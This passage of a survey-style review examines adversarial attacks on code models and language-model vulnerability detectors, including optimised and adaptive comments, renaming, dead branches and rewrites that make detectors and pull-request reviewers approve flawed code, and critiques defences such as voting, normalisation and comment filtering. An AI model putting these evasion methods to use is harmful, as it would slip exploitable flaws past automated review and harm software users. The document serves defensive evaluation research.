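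In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for unnatural names instead of unstable answers. They asked GPT-4 to rate how natural the names were in more than 50,000 adversarial examples, on a scale of one to five. ALERT's examples averaged 1.94, although the programmers in ALERT's own study had rated its names close to 4. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4 which version was adversarial and showed it the original program, where any replacement name looks worse by comparison.

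Mu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, EP-Shield, on GPT-4's ratings and attempts to restore sensible names. EP-Shield rates a program and renames the identifiers that look wrong. The table shows the percentage of stored adversarial examples on which each defence restored CodeBERT's correct answer.

| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | Renaming by GPT-4 | Renaming by EP-Shield |
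|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.3 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.2 | 98.2 | 95.9 |
| Code summarisation | 74.7 | 92.0 | 91.1 |

The improvement of up to 83% over adversarial fine-tuning reported in the abstract comes from CodeGPT on clone detection, where fine-tuning restored only 16% of ALERT's examples and had evidently gone wrong. The vulnerability task was also much easier than Devign. The undefended CodeBERT classified 98.9% of the task's programs correctly, and ALERT succeeded on only 1.7% of them.

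These rates seem to assume that EP-Shield renames every adversarial example, whatever its rating. Mu and colleagues suggest treating programs rated 2 or lower as attacked. But for summarisation on CodeBERT, GPT-4 rated 43% of BeamAttack's examples 3 or higher, and EP-Shield restored 88% of BeamAttack's examples, which would be hard if it renamed only those rated 2 or lower. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary code. At a threshold of 2, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 3.9% of unedited programs in vulnerability detection and 9.5% in summarisation. At 4, it flagged more than 60% on every task. Even 3.9% is high if attacks are rare. If ten of 10,000 functions were attacked, EP-Shield would wrongly flag about 390 of the others.

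EP-Shield also worked against RNNS, a renaming attack absent from its training data, restoring 87% to 99.5% of the correct answers depending on the model. The figure was only 69% to 77% on authorship attribution. One likely reason is that an author's choice of names helps identify them, and a purifier that substitutes conventional names removes that evidence.

EP-Shield can change only names, so it leaves inserted code and rewritten loops as they are. Its rating could even help an attacker. Mu and colleagues propose using it to constrain future attacks, which would search only among names that EP-Shield rates as natural.

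### Rewriting every program in a standard form

A normaliser does not need to decide whether a program looks suspicious. It rewrites every program according to fixed rules, for example by numbering the variables in order of appearance, deleting code that never runs and turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop. If $N(x)$ is the normalised form of program $x$, the model answers $f_\theta(N(x))$, and

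$$N(x)=N(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f_\theta(N(x))=f_\theta(N(x'))$$

Normalisation gives a complete guarantee against all edits that its rules undo, however the attacker searches for them. The renamed version of `range` from the first section, the version with an `if (0)` block and the version with a `while` loop would all normalise to the same text as the original.

The fourth version, which declares `high` before `low`, would not. The normaliser numbers variables in order of appearance, so it would also swap these two variables' names throughout the function, and an edit to two lines would change many more. A further rule could sort independent declarations, but no set of rules can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, so the attacker can look for another gap. For example, a rule that deletes `if (0)` may miss `if (n * (n + 1) % 2)`, whose condition is always false because the product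 of two consecutive integers is even.

*CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) normalises code at several levels. It addresses attacks that rename identifiers, insert dead code or replace structures with equivalent ones, which is a wider range of edits than CodeDenoise or EP-Shield covers. It leaves out attacks that insert calls to malicious or invented library functions, on the grounds that these change a program's behaviour and that other checks would catch them.

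The CoDefense repository applies the normaliser to the training, validation and test data, which suggests that the defender has to retrain the model on normalised code. This gives up part of the advantage of a prediction-time defence, but there is a good reason to retrain. When Yefet and colleagues removed variable names only at test time, code2vec lost about twice as much F1 as when it had also been trained without them. The CoDefense repository also supplies stored adversarial examples for testing, but these cannot reveal edits that the normaliser's rules miss.

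### Voting over a hundred misspelt copies

EnBecome, a defence that Han and colleagues introduced in March 2026, has the model label 100 variants of each program and returns the most common label. To make each variant, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in them, making the same change at every occurrence of a name. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. EnBecome doesn't need access to the model's parameters or confidence scores.

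The method relies on adversarial names being fragile. An attack chooses a name for its effect on one network, and changing a few letters may remove that effect while the rest of the program still supports the correct answer. Han and colleagues compared EnBecome with SPACE and RoPGen on CodeBERT, using the attacks MHM (which samples random names), ALERT, and CODA (which copies names and structures from programs of another class). All figures are percentages.

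| Defence | Clean accuracy, defects | ASR, MHM | ASR, ALERT | ASR, CODA | Average ASR, defects | Average ASR, clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86 | 36.12 | 46.80 | 44.39 | 42.43 | 21.51 |
| SPACE | 64.23 | 23.40 | 29.85 | 28.64 | 27.29 | 12.47 |
| RoPGen | 63.40 | 20.50 | 21.47 | 23.34 | 21.77 | 5.54 |
| EnBecome | 62.15 | 8.80 | 8.74 | 11.70 | 9.74 | 1.33 |

The paper gives RoPGen's average for clone detection as 3.52%, but the mean of the three underlying rates (2.19%, 3.92% and 10.51%) is 5.54%, which makes EnBecome's lead larger than reported. The abstract also reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy on defect detection, but the paper's results show a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%.

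With EnBecome, about 56% of all test functions were both correctly labelled and resistant to the adversarial examples, compared with 36% for the undefended model. These figures assume that the adversarial examples come from functions that CodeBERT first labelled correctly, as the rates suggest. Using 1,000 variants instead of 100 left the average ASR at about 10%, so the remaining errors do not come from voting over too few variants.

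Tian and colleagues also tried voting, but simply taking the majority answer for the programs that CodeDenoise flagged corrected only 1.5% of the model's errors. Those errors were not caused by an attack, however, and CodeDenoise renames only one identifier per copy. EnBecome also barely changes accuracy on unedited code. Voting seems to help mainly when an attack has pushed a program just over the decision boundary, and much less when the model already misclassifies the unedited program.

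Han and colleagues also used ALERT to test EnBecome on larger models:

| Model | Clean accuracy, alone | Clean accuracy, EnBecome | ASR, alone | ASR, EnBecome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.9 | 62.2 | 46.8 | 8.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.3 | 63.1 | 79.1 | 25.5 |
| CodeT5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 77.9 | 13.3 |
| StarCoder | 50.1 | 49.0 | 86.5 | 30.0 |
| CodeLlama | 48.2 | 45.8 | 68.7 | 28.7 |

Before any attack, the two large language models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, were about as accurate as random guessing at finding flaws. EnBecome made their answers more stable, but many of those answers were probably right by luck, so the results are weak evidence that voting would protect a language model that could find flaws. The results are more encouraging for sorting short programs by the problem they solve, because the model already did that task well. EnBecome cut the attack success rate there from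 32.1% to 1.9%, with accuracy still at 96.7%.

How much computation EnBecome saves depends on how many programs the defender needs to check. It took 0.724 seconds to classify a function, compared with 0.015 for a model trained with SPACE. Han and colleagues list another 1,328 seconds as preparation, but that time went into generating variants for 1,000 test functions, and every new function needs its own variants. This brings EnBecome's total to about 2.05 seconds per function. At that rate, SPACE makes up for its 37 minutes of training after about 1,100 functions, and RoPGen makes up for its 39 hours after about 69,000. A company that scans every change to a large codebase could pass 1,100 functions quickly. EnBecome makes more sense when nobody can retrain the model or when there is little code to check.

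### What a vote can certify

EnBecome is a form of randomised smoothing, a method first developed for image classifiers. The method replaces a model's single answer with its most common answer over many randomly altered copies of the input. (Srikant and colleagues smoothed the attacker's loss in a similar way to improve their search.) If an attacker changes a small part of the input, the change can affect only the copies in which that part survives, so each label's share of the votes can change only by a limited amount, which is the basis for certified robustness.

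The argument is easiest to follow if each variant replaces names with a fixed placeholder instead of misspelling them. Suppose program $x$ has $h$ identifiers, and each variant leaves $k$ of them, chosen at random, unchanged. Let $q(x,y)$ be the probability that the model gives label $y$ to a random variant. The attacker renames $r$ identifiers to produce $x'$.

Now make the same random choice of visible names in both programs. If the attacker renamed none of the visible ones, all the differences between the programs are behind placeholders. The two variants are then identical, and the model must give them the same label. The probability that at least one renamed identifier is visible is

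$$\beta = 1-\binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

Only in those cases can the attacker change the model's label, so

$$q(x',y)\;\ge\; q(x,y)-\beta$$

If the right-hand side is above one half, $y$ keeps its majority whatever new names the attacker picks. The largest $r$ for which this holds is the certified radius.

The defender has to estimate $q(x,y)$ from 100 votes, so EnBecome uses a lower bound $\underline{q}$ with 99.9% confidence. If a function has eight identifiers, 90% of them is 7.2, so EnBecome alters seven names and leaves one, which gives $k=1$ and $\beta=r/8$. If 98 of the 100 variants get the correct label, the lower bound is about 0.893, the value of $q$ at which 98 or more correct votes have a probability of 0.001.

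| Renamed identifiers $r$ | $\beta$ | $\underline{q}-\beta$ | Majority guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.768 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.643 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.518 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.393 | No |

The certified radius is 3. In their theorem, Han and colleagues subtract a slightly smaller amount, $\beta$ times an upper bound on $q(x,y)$. They derive it by multiplying the probability that the model gives label $y$ by the probability that a renamed identifier is visible, which is valid only if the two events are independent. The events may well be dependent, since the model's label depends on which names are visible. Subtracting $\beta$ alone avoids the problem. In this example the upper bound is about 0.998 and the radius is 3 either way, but in a closer vote the difference could change the radius.

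Even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.933, so $\beta$ must be below 0.433 and the radius cannot exceed 43% of the names. More votes would raise this limit towards one half but not beyond it, because an attacker who renames half of the identifiers can influence at least half of the variants. The certified share is smaller for longer functions. With 20 identifiers, two of which stay visible, a unanimous vote certifies four renamings, or a fifth of the names.

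### The average radius of 1.63 identifiers

For defect detection, Han and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.63 in functions that average 6.55 identifiers. The radius covers 29% of a function's names on average. For clone detection, the figures are 2.39, 8.20 and 31%. These averages don't support the abstract's claim that changes to no more than 1.63 identifiers are "provably ineffective", because each function has its own whole-number radius. With one name left visible, a function with one or two identifiers has a radius of zero, so even a single renaming might change its label.

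It is also unclear which functions the average includes. EnBecome computes a radius only when the majority label is correct, which excludes about 38% of the functions. The reported average share of certified names, 29%, probably leaves these functions out, because if they counted as zero, the average could be at most 0.62 × 43%, or 27%.

The reported radii may also be one too high. The theorem covers changes to up to $r$ identifiers. But EnBecome, as described, raises $r$ until the condition fails, returns that value, and guarantees the label only for changes to fewer than $r$ identifiers. For the function in the table, it would return 4. If the published averages follow this description, the average number of renamings a function can withstand is closer to 0.63 than 1.63.

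### Placeholders in the proof, misspellings in practice

More seriously, the proof describes a different defence from the one Han and colleagues tested. It requires the two variants to be identical whenever the attacker's changes are hidden. They are identical if a placeholder covers both the old name and the new one, but generally not if EnBecome misspells the names. For example, `low` might become `lQw` while `ttypes` becomes `ttyQpes`, so the model still receives two different programs.

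An artificial detector shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose it labels a function "safe" if any name has more than 12 characters and "flawed" otherwise. The names in `range` have at most six characters, so none can grow beyond 12 even if EnBecome makes as many edits to a name as it has characters. All 100 variants are therefore labelled "flawed", and if one of the five names stays unaltered in each variant, EnBecome certifies a radius of 2. The attacker then renames `low` to a string of 40 characters. Random insertions and deletions leave it far longer than 12 in practically every variant, so all 100 votes change to "safe" after a single renaming.

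Real detectors do not follow such a simple rule, and misspelling probably removes much of what makes an adversarial name effective. But a certificate is supposed to hold for every model and every choice of name, and this one does not. The experiments support EnBecome as a practical defence against the attacks that Han and colleagues used, but they do not fill the gap in the proof.

Using real placeholders would make the guarantee apply to renaming, but the theorem would then have to subtract $\beta$ instead of the smaller amount it subtracts now. Accuracy would probably fall, because the model would have to classify functions with about 90% of their names hidden. Code2vec lost 20 points when its names were removed at test time, which suggests that the drop could be substantial for a model that has not trained on such code. Han and colleagues would need to measure accuracy and radius again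 for this version.

### Edits that rename nothing

Even a repaired certificate would apply only to renaming. Han and colleagues define the distance between two programs as the number of identifiers that differ, and assume everything else is the same. If an attacker turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, no identifier changes, but the variants of the two programs are never identical because the loop is visible in all of them. The same applies to dead code, reordered statements and text inside strings, so a certified radius of 3 does not protect a function against one added `if (0)` block.

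The only evidence on structural edits comes from CODA, which rewrites loops and branches before it renames identifiers. EnBecome reduced CODA's ASR in defect detection from 44.4% to 11.7%, but this may not show that it protects against structural edits. CODA lost about half of its success rate on CodeBERT when its designers removed the renaming step, so EnBecome may have disrupted only the names and left the structural edits with too little effect to change the label. An attack that used only structural edits would settle the question, but Han and colleagues did not run one.

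### Replaying attacks against the vote

Han and colleagues calculate ASR as the share of a set of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. They do not say that they reran MHM, ALERT or CODA against the voting model. They probably generated the examples on the undefended model and then tested the voting model on them. If so, 9.74% is a lower limit on how often a new attack would succeed.

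Replay is likely to overstate the strength of a voting defence in particular, because many of the stored examples probably need only a small disturbance to return to their original label, and EnBecome disturbs nearly every name. SPACE may have benefited from replay as well. In the SPACE paper, ALERT's success rate against GraphCodeBERT fell by only about a seventh, whereas Han and colleagues report a fall of more than a third for CodeBERT, although the difference between the two models could also explain this gap.

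An adaptive attacker would search for a program that remains misleading after the misspelling:

$$\max_{x'\in T(x)}\;\Pr_{s}\big[f_\theta(s)\ne y\big]$$

where $s$ is a random variant of $x'$. The share of wrong votes provides a score for this search. If EnBecome reveals only the winning label, an attacker with a copy of the underlying model can generate the variants and count the votes independently. The attacker could then keep the names that survive misspelling best, or put misleading words into strings and dead code, where EnBecome alters nothing except identifiers.

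Such a search would be slow but feasible for a researcher. Strike, the strongest of the recent attacks on CodeBERT, averaged 1,505 queries per function in vulnerability detection. If it needed no more queries than before, at 2.05 seconds per vote it would take about 51 minutes per function, or three and a half days for 100 functions. Han and colleagues spent longer than that training RoPGen for clone detection.

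## Language models as vulnerability detectors

Software teams increasingly use a general-purpose language model to check proposed code changes before merging them. The team writes an instruction in plain English, adds the code, and blocks the change if the model reports a vulnerability. These teams have no training set to add adversarial examples to, and often no access to the model's weights.

A closed language model often gives no confidence score to guide a search such as ALERT or Strike, but it usually explains its answer, and an attacker can learn more from the explanation than from a score. Comments also matter more, because a language model can treat them as evidence about the program, while CodeBERT takes them in as tokens. The compiler discards comments, so an attacker can write almost anything in them without changing what the program does.

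### Complete resistance to five kinds of edit

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tests six language models on 5,000 C and C++ functions with known flaws, using the same instruction for each model. One of them, CodeAstra, was fine-tuned for vulnerability detection. The attack places a short piece of text in one of five positions: an identifier, a comment, the name of an unused macro, a block that the compiler skips because a debugging option is off, or a dead branch.

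The attack uses the same text for every function. Sun and colleagues optimised this text on ten functions, using the gradients of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and then transferred it unchanged to the six target models. For three open models, they also optimised text directly on the target. They counted an attack as successful only if the model detected the flaw before the edit and gave a valid answer of "benign" after it. Malformed answers counted as failed attacks.

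An attacker needs only one of the five variants to work. Sun and colleagues therefore report complete resistance, the share of detected flaws that the model still detects under every variant. If $D$ is the set of flaws detected before the attack and $R_k$ the subset that the model still detects under variant $k$, then

$$\text{CR}=\frac{|R_1\cap R_2\cap R_3\cap R_4\cap R_5|}{|D|}$$

The success rates of individual variants do not determine complete resistance, the share of detected flaws on which every variant fails. Against GPT-5-mini, each of the five variants succeeded on between 10.6% and 28.1% of detected flaws. Complete resistance could therefore have been anywhere from 3.8%, if no successes overlapped, to 71.9%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

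The table gives percentages. For the three models with both kinds of attack, it shows the results for text optimised on the target. The last column is the share of all 5,000 flaws that the model detects whichever variant the attacker picks.

| Detector | Source of the attack text | Flaws detected, unedited | Safe functions flagged | Complete resistance | Flaws detected under all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
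| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | Transfer | 73.6 | 54.4 | 55.96 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Transfer | 46.0 | 36.2 | 13.00 | 6.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | Target | 99.0 | – | 9.61 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Transfer | 22.4 | 11.0 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Target | 31.0 | 16.8 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CodeAstra | Target | 69.1 | 70.0 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Several of these detectors performed poorly even before any attack. CodeAstra flagged safe functions as often as flawed ones, so its detections were almost uninformative. GPT-5-mini was the best at distinguishing safe functions from flawed ones, but it still flagged more than half of the safe ones. A model that tends to answer "vulnerable" may be harder to push towards "benign", which could explain GPT-5-mini's resistance, but only in part, because CodeAstra flagged even more safe code and had almost no resistance. *SoK* (2025), which compared six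 language models with a fine-tuned UniXcoder, likewise concluded that clean accuracy does not predict robustness.

Invalid edits are unlikely to explain the results. Of the 1,434 functions that could be compiled, all still compiled after editing with four of the variants, and 90.9% did after renaming. Sun and colleagues counted edits that broke compilation as failed attacks. They did not run the programs, but comments, skipped blocks and dead branches have no effect when a program runs.

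### Random text and optimised text

To measure how much the optimisation contributed, Sun and colleagues also filled the comment with random tokens of the same length. The random text hid 13.2% of the detected flaws, compared with 91.5% for the optimised text. The 91.5% figure is for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using text that was optimised on a smaller model of the same family and not tuned to the target.

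Random comments hide far fewer flaws than optimised ones because few strings push a model strongly towards "benign". A comment of 20 printable characters can take about $10^{39}$ forms, and a random test tries only a handful, whereas an optimiser guided by gradients can improve the text over hundreds of steps. Of the 1,121 flaws that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had detected, the optimised comment hid 1,026. Random comments would have hidden about 148, and a tester who used them could have reported 87% robustness. Random edits can show how a detector copes with accidental differences between programs, but they set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

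Testing a model with text optimised on a different model can also understate the danger. Random renaming succeeded in 7% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. Transferred names succeeded less often than random ones on CodeAstra (4.7%) and StarCoder2 (1.3%). When Sun and colleagues optimised the names on CodeAstra itself, the success rate rose to 85.4%. Optimising them on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised its rate from 26.9% to 92.6%, which took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

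Even an attack optimised on the target model may miss the worst case. Against Llama-3.1-8B, transferred comments succeeded 64.5% of the time, but comments optimised on Llama itself succeeded only 42.0% of the time, so the search on Llama had evidently missed comments that would have worked.

Both GPT models were tested only on transferred text, so their complete resistance rates of 13.00% and 55.96% are best read as upper limits. When Sun and colleagues tried names optimised on the larger Qwen model against GPT-5-mini, the attack's success rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They take this as a sign that GPT-5-mini's resistance was not due to the weaker source model. But both source models are from the Qwen family, and a search that queried GPT-5-mini directly might find weaknesses that no Qwen model shares.

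### Comments adapted to the detector's explanation

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) searches for code comments that make a vulnerability detector miss a flaw. The attacker is a coding agent that writes a new C or C++ function with a missing null-pointer check, which typically crashes the program, and adds a comment with a false reason why the code is safe. The project must still build and pass its available tests. If the detector flags the function, a language model (Qwen3.6-27B) reads the detector's explanation and revises the comment, for up to five rounds with ten styles of comment in each.

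They tested four detectors on 125 such functions and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

| Detector | Underlying model | ASR, one fixed comment | ASR, adaptive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B, trained to find vulnerabilities | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason about them | 6.3% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini, with similar past flaws as reference | 2.6% | 95.5% |
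| VulTrial | GPT-4o, as several agents that debate | 17.3% | 100.0% |

The fixed comment stood directly above the flaw and named the right pointer, but the detectors usually dismissed it as unverifiable. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attribute the adaptive attack's greater success to adapting the comment to the detector's reasoning. The number of attempts must also explain part of the difference, since the fixed comment had one and the adaptive attack had up to 60. A control with 60 different fixed comments would have separated the two effects. The attack also worked on use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, with success rates from 73.1% to 100%.

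Successful comments made claims about code that the detector could not see, such as a guarantee that another function never passes a null pointer. A reviewer with the whole project could check such a claim by looking up the other function, but a detector that receives only one function cannot. Attackers can therefore exploit the same missing context that makes function-level benchmarks unreliable.

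### Rewriting by another language model

In *AdvCodeGen* (2026), Jung, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the working code rather than add comments or dead branches. The rewrites follow 19 rules for control flow, nesting depth, names and types, and operators. A parser finds where each rule can be used, the attack picks one of the usable rules at random, and the model makes the change. If the detector still finds the flaw, the attack tries again, with up to four rewrites in a row.

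AdvCodeGen attacked six fine-tuned models, from CodeT5 with 60 million parameters to StarCoder2 with 3 billion, so the results do not apply directly to prompted detectors. Averaged over BigVul and Devign, it succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for CODA and 16.1% for ALERT. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the code without rules succeeded 33.9% of the time, and telling it to evade the detector succeeded 30.2% of the time, so the rules helped more than stating the goal did.

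AdvCodeGen's reported lead over older attacks is probably overstated. Jung and colleagues limited the older attacks to five candidate replacements per token. Under that limit, ALERT succeeded on 22.2% of CodeBERT's Devign detections, although its designers had reported 53.6%. Jung and colleagues' paper also gives two figures for AdvCodeGen against CodeBERT on Devign, 29.2% and 18.9%, and the published average matches the lower one.

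GPT-4o-mini sometimes broke the programs it rewrote. Jung and colleagues applied the rules to 160 C++ exercises that came with tests, and 11 no longer passed after four rewrites. The functions in the attack had no tests, so a similar share may have changed behaviour.

Adversarial training raised CodeBERT's accuracy on AdvCodeGen's examples from 37.2% to 97.7%, and CodeT5's from 30.2% to 81.4%. Each test set had only about 43 stored examples, and Jung and colleagues do not report attacking the retrained models again. The original models were also right on about a third of the examples, even though these were described as successful attacks, and the reason is unclear.

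### Protection against comments

The simplest defence is a form of normalisation in which a parser deletes all comments before the code reaches the model. Sun and colleagues also removed preprocessor lines, which reduced the success rate of three of their five attack variants to zero. Attacks that used renaming or dead branches worked as well as before.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against deleting comments because earlier studies had found that comments help detectors. In tests by Sun and colleagues, however, deleting comments increased the number of flaws detected by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1% for CodeAstra. Across five models, the share of safe functions flagged as vulnerable changed by between −6.6 and +1.8 percentage points. Deleting comments therefore appears to do little harm for those models. Deleting preprocessor lines is riskier because they may define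 a limit that determines whether a flaw exists.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru instead tried four mitigations that keep at least some comments. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Mitigation | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 91.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9 | 93.8 | 42.3 | 99.0 |
| The same, with the code analysed first | 91.3 | 92.9 | 48.6 | 100.0 |
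| Separate analysis of code without comments | 49.6 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 96.2 |
| Filter for unverifiable comments (stored attacks) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Instructions alone did almost nothing to protect three of the detectors. Vul-RAG is an exception that Wu and Nita-Rotaru pass over when they call such instructions weak. A plain instruction more than halved the attack's success against Vul-RAG and worked slightly better than the separate analysis.

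In the separate analysis, the detector first judges a copy of the code without comments, then receives that judgement along with the full code. VulnLLM-R never reversed a correct first judgement, even when the attacker kept revising the comment. VulTrial almost always did, because its agents then debate the judgement and one of them is assigned to defend the code.

The filter, a second language model that removes comments whose claims cannot be confirmed from the visible code, has low figures because its test was easier. Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran it only on the final comments from earlier searches, and no attacker revised a comment to get past it. Such an attack might well succeed, because the filter is itself a language model reading untrusted text. All 125 functions in the benchmark were vulnerable, so it cannot show whether any of these mitigations causes more false alarms.

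### Protection against names and dead code

Sun and colleagues tested majority voting as a defence against adversarial identifier names. The detector classified five copies of each function, each with up to two identifiers renamed at random, and the most common answer became the final one. The attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 34.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85.4% to 82.7% for CodeAstra, and from 16.3% to 14.6% for StarCoder2.

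They conclude that optimised names withstand small random changes. A simpler explanation is that most copies still contained the adversarial name. If a function has eight identifiers and each copy renames two, the name has a three-in-four chance of surviving in each copy, and it survives in at least three of the five copies about 90% of the time. EnBecome altered most names in every copy and did much better, though probably only against stored attacks. The small gains here are therefore weak evidence against voting in general.

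Their test of adversarial fine-tuning was more demanding. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on successful attacks of all five kinds, then optimised new text against the hardened model.

| Variant | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Skipped block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Macro name | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Dead branch | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |

Renaming became twice as effective, reaching 89.6%, even though the training data included renamed functions. Results vary between runs of the optimiser, but renaming averaged 31.1% over three runs on the original model, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the rise is well outside that variation. A test with stored attack text could not have revealed this new weakness. The share of detected flaws that were still detected under every variant rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while the share of flaws detected in unedited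 code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. The hardened model therefore detected only about 1% of all flaws under every variant.

Sun and colleagues propose combining defences, for example by adding a purifier such as EP-Shield, which replaces suspicious names. If comments and preprocessor lines were also deleted, dead branches would be the only one of the five positions without a defence. The team did not test the combination.

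A language model cannot detect vulnerabilities in code it never receives. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 open-source scanners built around language models and constructed a file that six of them dropped before it reached the model. Five of those six did not report the omission. A scanner should therefore list any code it skipped, so that users do not assume a clean report covers all the code.

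### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models seem harder to mislead with comments. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 code samples with eight comment variants each. Adversarial comments mostly failed, which agrees with the low success of the single fixed comment in the ALIBI experiments, so the result does not show how well these models would resist comments adapted to their answers.

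Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, ran adaptive attacks on newer models. Their benchmark contains 159 real vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit, and an attack succeeds only if the reviewer approves code that the exploit still breaks. ALIBI's comments succeeded in 2 of the 159 cases (1.3%) against both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

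The fall from over 90% could be due to better models, but it could also be due to how the attack was tested and measured. These reviewers could run the code, the attacker had at most five attempts and one style of comment, and the rate covers all 159 flaws. The success rate fell similarly for an attack that rewrites the description of the proposed change. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that this attack succeeded on all 17 flaws tested with the coding agent Claude Code, but Gong and colleagues measured success rates of 8.2% against Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5.

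Changing the code worked better. The attacker fixed the problem the reviewer had named but left the vulnerability exploitable in another way, and obtained approval in 20.8% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 15.7% against GPT-5.5. These edits change the program's behaviour, so they are not semantics-preserving transformations. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44.0%. Withholding the reviewer's explanation and the location of the problem lowered the code-only rate against Sonnet 5 from 20.8% to 11.9%, but made the feedback less useful to honest programmers.

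Gong and colleagues then repeated the 33 successful code revisions against stricter reviewers, and the attacker could still adapt. Replacing Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 stopped 18 of them. Requiring a conventional static analysis stopped 20, and asking Sonnet 5 to check whether the underlying cause was gone stopped 23. A reviewer that received the original exploit and had to run it stopped 29, but reviewers of new code rarely have an exploit to run. All of these reviewers approved the developers' genuine repairs for the same 33 flaws. The root-cause check cost about $52 for the whole set, compared with $12 for the ordinary review. The test covered only attacks that had beaten the ordinary reviewer, so it does not show whether the stricter reviewers would approve flawed code that the ordinary one had rejected.

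Behaviour-preserving edits still affect the newest models. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool that program owners can use to make outsiders' language models find fewer flaws. A coding agent chooses from fixed rewriting rules and adapts them to the program. A detector running GPT-6.1 Sol found 30% of the flaws after these edits. The edits reportedly hid 52% of the flaws it had detected before, which implies that it originally found 62.5%. Renaming alone hid 12% of the detected flaws, and free rewriting by a language model hid none. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of only 40 flaws, so the exact rates are uncertain. A malicious contributor could use the same kind of edits to get a flaw past a reviewer.

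## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the evaluation gaps return

The eight cases run from code2vec in 2019 to commercial language models in 2026. Attackers needed less access over time. Early attacks used the model's gradients, while most later ones use only a confidence score or a written explanation. The edits also spread from variable names to loops, comments and macros. Researchers' tests of their defences have changed much less. The table covers the main defence from each case. "By rule" means that the researchers relied on their edit rules to preserve behaviour.

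| Case | Attacker's access | Edits | Defence | Attack rerun on the defended model? | Edits absent from training? | Check on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec (Yefet and colleagues) | White-box | Renaming, an unused variable | Name removal, outlier filter, adversarial training | Filter: no. Adversarial training: not stated | Partly: trained on renaming, also tested on the unused variable | By rule |
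| seq2seq (Srikant and colleagues) | White-box | Renaming, inserted code, replaced `true` and `false` | Adversarial training | Yes, at one site | No | By rule, though print statements change the output |
| Authorship (Quiring and colleagues, then RoPGen) | Scores, or none | Coding style | Training on rewritten programs | Not stated for the tree search | No, similar edits | Quiring and colleagues ran the programs; RoPGen by rule |
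| SPACE | Scores | Renaming | Shifted identifier embeddings | Apparently, for renaming | Three kinds in code search, without a search | By rule |
| Strike | Scores | Renaming, inserted lines, rewritten loops, reordering | Fine-tuning on adversarial examples | No | Not separately | Static rules; most programs compiled and run |
| Risse and Böhme | None needed | 11 kinds, without a search | Training on transformed code | No search to rerun | Yes, every pair of edits | By rule |
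| EnBecome | Scores | Renaming, some rewritten structures | Vote over misspelt copies | Not stated, probably not | Structural edits only together with renaming | By the original attacks' rules |
| Language models (Sun and colleagues) | White-box or transfer | Names, comments, macros, skipped blocks, dead branches | Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes, with newly optimised text | No | Compiled where possible, not run |

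In three cases the researchers searched for attacks again on the hardened model, and only Risse and Böhme systematically tested edits left out of training. None of the main experiments did both. The closest is a side experiment on ClawSAT, in which models fine-tuned only on inserted code were less robust to attacks that included renaming.

The success rates in different rows cannot be ranked against each other. Strike succeeded more than twice as often against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection as in clone detection, and tasks also differ in what counts as a harmless edit.

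### Testing on the edits used in training

Machine learning researchers normally keep test programs out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorising them. However, the same kinds of edits can still appear in both sets. If one tool renames variables in both, the test measures how well the model handles a familiar edit on unfamiliar programs. This overlap is easy to miss because no program occurs twice. When Risse and Böhme tested models on edits that were not used in training, the protection gained from training on edited programs disappeared.

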